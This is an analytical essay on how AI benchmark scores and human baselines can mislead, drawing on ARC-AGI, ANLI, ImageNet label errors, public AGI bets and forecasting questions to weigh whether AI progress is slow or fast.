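A model's score can also look low because the human score it is compared with is too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

ARC Prize's leaderboard gives people 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the newer puzzles are easier. The 98% was the score of one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the 100% means at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it within two attempts. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved the whole set.

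To estimate how well a typical tester did, the author read from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score models. About 9 or 10 people tried each puzzle, so the average success rate was between

4.8/10 = 48% and 4.8/9 ≈ 53%.

The true figure may be lower, because some puzzles have two or more grids to complete and a person who got only one right still counted as a solver.

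This estimate is uncertain for several reasons. The chart seems to cover only about 350 of the 1,000 public training puzzles, so it may contain an error. ARC Prize's website gives a human average of 60% but doesn't make clear which puzzles that covers, and its technical paper gives 75%, apparently because that average includes many easier training puzzles. The figure of 9 or 10 people is an average over all the puzzles, and the number for these 120 could be different. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

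GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the listed human score of 100% but about the same as the average human tester. The 100% is close to a measure of competence, since it shows that people can solve these puzzles, while a model's percentage measures performance. A comparable figure for machines would count a puzzle as solved if at least two out of ten models had solved it.

The testers' performance also depended on the conditions. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on the first ARC puzzles, warns that average scores depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part. The online workers in that study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

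Some very hard puzzles may also have got in by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 26%.

The LessWrong author also suspected that some puzzles had several equally good answers, which would limit anyone's score, and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize. Few of the puzzles can therefore be hopelessly ambiguous, and the low human average must come mostly from difficulty and the test conditions.

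The human "100%" on ARC-AGI-3 needs the same caution. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed the game in 145 (42%) of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. In one game, only 2 of 14 people did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's own scoring rule, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was much closer to the average tester's estimated score than to 100%. Other human baselines are uncertain because few people took part. SimpleBench's, for example, had nine participants.

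### Questions chosen because models fail them

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer builds a benchmark from the 100 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on this benchmark, although it answered 90% of the original questions correctly. If it got some of the 100 wrong by chance, it will score higher when tested on them again, without having learned anything.

Another model's score depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first model's. If the mistakes are exactly the same, it will also score 0%. If they are unrelated, and it is also right 90% of the time in general, it will score about 90%. In that case, a chart of the two scores would appear to show enormous progress, even though the models are equally good.

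Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2019, shows this effect in real data. It uses the same task as MultiNLI. Paid workers read a short passage and tried to write a statement that a particular model would label wrongly. Other people checked the labels of the statements that fooled the model, and the test items came from those they confirmed. The workers tried to fool BERT in round 1 and versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model with more training, in rounds 2 and 3.

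The table shows scores for BERT and RoBERTa trained only on the older datasets SNLI and MultiNLI. Random guessing would get about 33%.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 by design, because the test kept only statements that had fooled it. Only about 18% of the statements workers wrote to fool BERT were confirmed to have done so, so it usually got the label right. RoBERTa scored 4 points higher than BERT on MultiNLI but nearly 48 points higher on round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, where workers had targeted other RoBERTa models, RoBERTa did worse than BERT and worse than guessing.

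RoBERTa scored 47.6% on round 1 of ANLI without having seen any ANLI items, and 73.8% after also training on ANLI. That training therefore accounts for only 26.2 of the 73.8 points separating RoBERTa from BERT, which scored zero.

But selection only partly explains the low scores. GPT-3, which came out later and played no part in building the dataset, scored only 34% to 40% when given a few examples to follow. The workers had evidently found weaknesses that many models of the time shared. Their success rate is a better measure of progress within the project, and it fell from about 18% of statements in round 1 to about 8% in round 2.

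Designers can produce a similar effect without filtering individual questions. ARC Prize says its series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general AI, so each new version concentrates on what the latest models can't do. A first score near zero is therefore partly a result of the design, as it is for HumanSightBench, which left out questions that were already easy for models.

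### Wrong answers in the key

A system loses a point for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets, including the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that most researchers use for testing. A program picked out 5,440 of these photographs for which trained networks confidently predicted a different label from the official one. For each photograph, five people then chose the official label, the networks' label, both or neither.

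The reviewers confirmed the official label for 2,524 photographs and found a problem with the other 2,916, or 5.8% of the whole set. In 1,428 cases most of them preferred the networks' label, and in 293 they thought neither label fitted. In 597 both labels were correct, for example because the photograph showed two things. They could not agree about the remaining 598.

On the 1,428 + 293 = 1,721 photographs with a wrong label, a system that names the object correctly gets no credit. With one guess per photograph, the most it can score is

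(50,000 − 1,721) / 50,000 ≈ 96.6%.

If it also loses the point on every photograph with two correct labels and every disputed one, its limit is 94.2%. The real limit could be even lower, because nobody checked the photographs that the program didn't pick out. The old ImageNet contest reduced this problem by allowing five guesses, so a program could name both objects in a picture.

A system can exceed the limit only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, which does happen because the training labels contain similar mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels, and that the smaller networks often did better on photographs whose labels had been corrected. So errors in the key can change how systems rank as well as lower their scores.

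Marking correct answers as wrong distorts the scores of the best systems most, because they make few mistakes of their own. In 2022, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every mistake made by a few leading networks on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per photograph. The networks scored about 97%, and nearly half of their supposed mistakes were correct.

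## Tests named in advance and the speed at which they fall

The choice of questions can lower scores, as when a designer builds a benchmark from a model's mistakes, or raise them, as when a company reports only the tests its model does well on. People also revise their standards after seeing a result. Many researchers stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once computers were good at it, and designers of the Winograd schemas concluded that their challenge had failed as a test of common sense after machines passed it. These revisions may be right, but they make it hard to tell whether progress is slow or the standard has changed.

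A test set before anyone knows the result avoids this problem, so it is the fairest check on the claim that progress is slow. Its drawback is that any mistakes in the wording can't be corrected later.

### Marcus's five tasks

In 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected general AI by 2029, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined general AI as flexible intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with this definition. To make it testable, Marcus adapted five tasks from a list he had written with Ernest Davis, and predicted that in 2029 no AI would be able to:

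1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and conflicts, going beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or from talking to a non-expert, without just joining up existing libraries;
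5. take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. Other people raised the stake to $500,000 within a week, but Musk never replied. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

The task that requires the most expertise is probably the closest to being achieved. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra then converted the proof into checkable form. But this was a single proof, and Marcus's task is to convert any proof in the literature.

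Models are also close to passing the test on novels. Leading models correctly answer nearly every question about a single chapter, but they have more trouble with clues scattered through a whole book. There is less evidence on films, because most video benchmarks use short clips. A viewer also has to notice small details, such as where a character is looking, and four leading models got that wrong in the picture of the fox.

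Cooking is much further off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. In the coding task, a strict judge could reject almost any program, because few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug.

Marcus would lose even if AI failed at both cooking and coding. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, already thought he was very likely to lose. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows their estimates on related questions, including a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030. They gave 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs.

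### The bet with Brundage

Marcus made a harder list in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. They describe four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as at the limit of what the best people can do, apparently in this order:

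- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
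- **The best people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert any mathematical proof into checkable form.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges decides, and may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Some tailoring to individual tasks is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. They later narrowed the task about proofs to converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all resting on results already in computer-readable libraries. The AI has to get all 20 right.

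Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Brundage gives $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's place would need about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He published his first comments on GPT-6 Astra only the next day. The video game task leaves the judges a lot of discretion. Astra scored nearly 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and it finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. But Portal came out in 2007, so solutions to it are all over the internet. Tom's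 Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that in a 141-hour Minecraft test, Astra got further than any other AI system but wasted hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up.

Epoch AI found a larger gap in a card game the models did not know. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell far short of an expert human, who achieved about 20 of 21 objectives. Even with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than without it. Those models are older than Astra, and the bet requires only learning the basics of a game, but it concerns this kind of learning.

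Even if AI manages all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs it to manage two of the four hardest. Proofs are a good candidate for one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Alpöge and Claude announced in November might count as a discovery and so provide the other, although the bet asks for "little or no human involvement". Even if both counted, a single failure among the six easier tasks, such as one invented court case, would lose him the bet unless AI also wrote a prizewinning book or screenplay.

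Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The consultancy says he first helped write a definition of general AI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which are closer to superintelligence. The order is wrong, since the bet came ten months before the definition, but the complaint about difficulty is fair. In 2022 Marcus required three tasks out of five, none at the level of a Nobel or Pulitzer prize. A system could meet that standard and still fall well short of the one in the bet.

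### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. To count as "weakly general" for Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a single system has to meet four criteria:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a good set of Winograd schemas;
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
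- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, counted the first three as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different systems, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the standard schemas, just below the required score. GPT-4.5 persuaded 73% of judges that it was human, but the judges were students and paid volunteers in five-minute chats. Metaculus's administrators want well-informed judges who try to expose the machine.

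Newer models could surely do better on all three, but it may be impossible to check whether they meet the limit on SAT exams in their training data. That limit dates from 2020, before developers routinely trained models on much of the internet.

The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the Metaculus estimate was 3 September 2027. About a year earlier it had been 17 October 2027, so the estimate moved by about six weeks during a period of very rapid progress. Forecasters on this question have to predict when somebody will run the right test on an old Atari game and how the administrators will rule, which may have little to do with when AI becomes weakly general.

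The other question requires much more of the system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a different forecasting site, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions. It must control a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try, and average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.

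One of those subjects is virology, and in 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75%, though the robot requirement is probably the bigger obstacle.

In October 2025, the estimate on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was October 2033. By November 2026, it had moved three and a half years earlier, to 15 April 2030.

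### Ten forecasts for 2026

Shorter forecasts are easier to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (January 2026) names two tasks in each of five areas, one that it gives AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one that it gives a 20% chance. If those chances are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by then (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5).

By 13 August, AI had reached about four of the milestones. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, a month after an earlier Claude model finished a different one that had taken it several months. AI could probably make a simple story game that would sell a few dozen copies. It had also proved theorems worthy of a top journal, though perhaps it had not written the papers. The author concluded that AI was reaching the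 milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

In everyday organising, AI clearly could not plan a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could plan a child's birthday party for 20, which the author thought "really should be super easy". Two of the models under discussion, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, helped with the scoring, though the author overruled them in places. The author also notes that tasks which are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. This biases every test of this kind, including Marcus's.

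Fixed predictions can also prove enthusiasts wrong. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts. Four had failed, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so these are a poor sample of forecasts in general.

### Definitions made of many tests

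The definition that Forrester mentions comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, including Marcus, published in October 2025. They define general AI as a system that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrow a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of intelligence tests on people. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points.

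| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The weakest area is long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero because it does not keep learning from its users after training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap, for example by letting a model reread a very long record of past events. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 are a workaround of this kind. They were enough for games of a few hundred moves, but a new employee has to remember things for years.

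Weighting the ten abilities equally makes the total easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 out of 100, although it could never learn a job. The ten separate scores are more useful, and in 2025 they showed vision well behind mathematics.

Google DeepMind's framework, *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), gives AI systems two separate ratings, which AGI Society describes as how many things a system can do and how well it does them. A "competent" general AI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and an "expert" one would reach the top 10%. In 2023, *Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT as "emerging", one level below "competent". The framework has no fixed list of tasks, so two people can apply it to the same model and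 disagree.

Legg, one of those researchers, said in a 2023 interview that he would accept that general AI had arrived once a system matched people on a broad set of cognitive tests and nobody could find anything else that people can do and it cannot. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a similar approach in 2025. He would test a system on tens of thousands of tasks, then give a few hundred leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He would also look for exceptional feats, such as deriving relativity from the physics known in 1900.

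Both proposals fix a demanding rule in advance for when to stop testing, so the target does not move even though testers can keep searching for failures after the system is finished. GPT-6 Astra did not meet that rule in November 2026, because HumanSightBench had revealed an obvious flaw in the model's counting.

### How fast benchmarks fall

The next table compares the pace of progress on several benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is there for contrast. The first ARC-AGI-2 score is o3's, from the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The latest scores on the first two ARC tests come from ARC Prize, and the latest FrontierMath score comes from AGI Society.

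A rise from 90 to 95 is usually harder than one from 50 to 55, so the last column shows how long it took, on average, to halve the distance to 100. If that distance falls from d₀ to d₁ in m months, the halving time is

m / log₂(d₀/d₁).

On FrontierMath, the distance fell from 95 to 2.4 in 14 months. That is 5.3 halvings, or one every 2.6 months.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Later score | Months | Halving time (months) |
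|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 | 12.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20 | 98.5 (June 2026) | 79 | 13.8 |
| SimpleBench | October 2024 | 41.7 | 86.6 (September 2026) | 23 | 10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3 | 95.8 (November 2026) | 20 | 4.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5 | 97.6 (September 2026) | 14 | 2.6 |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 49.7 | 90.5, with tools (July 2026) | 6 | 2.5 |
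| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5 | 81.2 (November 2026) | 8 | 3.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's features | March 2026 | 0.5 | 99.95 (September 2026) | 6 | 0.5 |

Models improved as fast on BabyVision, a test of skills that children develop early, as on research mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always progresses more slowly on problems humans find easy. But the comparison depends on whether models use tools. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.7 without tools in August, which implies a halving time of about 13 months. That figure is too pessimistic because it compares a small model with the best one available in January, so the true pace without tools is probably between that and the pace with tools.

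Progress on SimpleBench looks slow, perhaps partly because some of the remaining gap cannot be closed. If 8% of its questions were faulty, the highest reachable score would be 92%, and the halving time would drop from 10.8 months to about 7. Progress on common sense would still be slower than progress on mathematics.

How fast a test falls depends at least as much on the year as on the subject. Programs made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 in its first four years. From the end of 2024, when the best competition entry scored 53.5%, the halving time was 3.6 months, close to that of its successors. FrontierMath also began slowly. Its best score on 21 December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold (2025), which put the halving time up to then at about 22 months. Over the next nine months, the halving time was less than two months. A low score a few months after release, like the one for counting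 on HumanSightBench, is therefore very weak evidence of slow progress.

Studies of many benchmarks also suggest that tests don't last as long as they used to. In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues showed that machines had taken more than a decade to reach human level on older benchmarks of handwriting and speech but only about a year on GLUE. Akhtar and colleagues report that keeping the test questions private made no difference to how often benchmarks became saturated, which counts against the suspicion that models do well mainly because they have memorised the answers. Benchmarks written by experts lasted better than those written by paid online workers.

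### The case for slow progress

People who think progress is slower than it looks usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Benchmark scores overstate what models can do.
2. New tests that are easy for people keep revealing basic failures in the strongest models.
3. Those failures matter when people use the models.
4. So progress on vision, language and common sense is slower than the headline results suggest.

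There is plenty of evidence that benchmark scores overstate ability. Models have answered questions about pictures they were not given and solved grid puzzles with the wrong rule. There is also evidence that a poor harness or a faulty answer key can make scores too low. But even if every score were too high, progress would not necessarily be slow. If a benchmark overstates ability by 20 points in both January and July, the improvement between them is real. The argument that progress is slow works only if the overstatement grows over time, as it would if developers trained more and more on puzzles like those in the test. This probably happened with some models on ARC-AGI-2, such as Inkling 2 Small, which did well there and very badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

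The second premise is also true, and Epoch AI's card game is another example. But designers find these failures by looking for them, and they often discard the questions that models get right. We would need to know how hard they have to look. In the ANLI project, the workers' success rate at fooling the model fell by more than half between the first two rounds. HumanSightBench does not report how many easy questions were discarded, so its results cannot show whether such failures are getting rarer.

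Marcus has argued for the third premise since long before language models. In his letter to Musk, he wrote that systems trained on huge amounts of data do well in common situations but badly in rare ones, where there is little data to learn from. In one of his examples, a Tesla that its owner had summoned across a mostly empty airport drove into a $3 million jet. He doubted that systems built with the methods of 2022 could reason, as people can, about something they had never seen before.

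Long tasks make even rare mistakes expensive. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices an error, it will complete a task of 100 steps

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time. With 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A benchmark would show hardly any difference between those two models, but only one of them could be trusted with a wedding. The author of *Hurtling through 2026* blames the failure to plan one on poor reliability and judgement. AGI Society also lists much lower scores for Astra on practical work than on mathematics, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer.

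A small gain in reliability can quickly turn a useless assistant into a useful one, so slow improvement on a benchmark may lead to fast improvement in use. Many failures are also easy to work around. A model that can't count rings in a picture can often write a program that does. Other failures, such as misjudging which way a cartoon fox is looking, matter to few people.

The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that the leading models are less capable in these areas than their best scores suggest. They provide little evidence about how fast models are improving, and since late 2024 the direct evidence has mostly pointed to fast progress.

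### Why progress is uneven

Progress has still been much faster in some areas than in others. Moravec argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, which explains why people are good at these things but not why a machine went from 50% to 90% on a children's vision test in six months. Three other explanations are about how developers train models.

One explanation is that training works best where a program can check the answers, because reinforcement learning depends on checking them. This is easy for mathematics, where software can verify a proof, and hard for a wedding, where the verdict takes months and depends on taste. The 2026 forecasts fit this explanation well, as does Marcus's comment that he would expect Astra to perform best where answers can be verified.

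A count of the mugs in an image is as easy to check as a sum, but models have been far worse at counting than at arithmetic. BabyVision reports that a small model gained only five points after training on puzzles with known answers. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a model whose encoder has lost the relevant detail rarely produces any except by luck.

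One explanation is that models get less training signal for perception. Developers have vast amounts of text that explains, step by step, how to prove a theorem or fix a program, but image captions leave out most visible details because anyone looking at the picture can see them. The jump in Qwen's BabyVision score between versions supports this explanation. The model's size and general design stayed the same, so most of the gain presumably came from better training. If so, perception is weak partly because developers have chosen to work on other things.

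Developers may also aim at popular benchmarks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that once a benchmark has a target score and a prize, laboratories will optimise until they reach it. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with GPT-5.2, which had scored 52.9% by itself on the semi-private ones. Poetiq left the model unchanged and wrote software that has it write a program for each puzzle, run the program and fix the errors, for under $8 a puzzle. This method works on the puzzles but does not help with everyday tasks such as planning a party.

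Targeting doesn't explain all the progress, because AI also improved outside the famous benchmarks. It could make cheap story games ahead of schedule, though nobody was selling a model on that ability. In the January forecasts, the areas without a famous benchmark were roughly on time or a little early, while mathematics, which has several, was far ahead. Targeting may account for some of that difference, but mathematics is also the area where answers are easiest to check, so the forecasts can't separate the two explanations. Counting in pictures could separate them, because it is easy to check but few developers had much reason to advertise their scores on it before HumanSightBench. If those scores now rise as quickly as BabyVision's did, lack of attention was probably the main obstacle.
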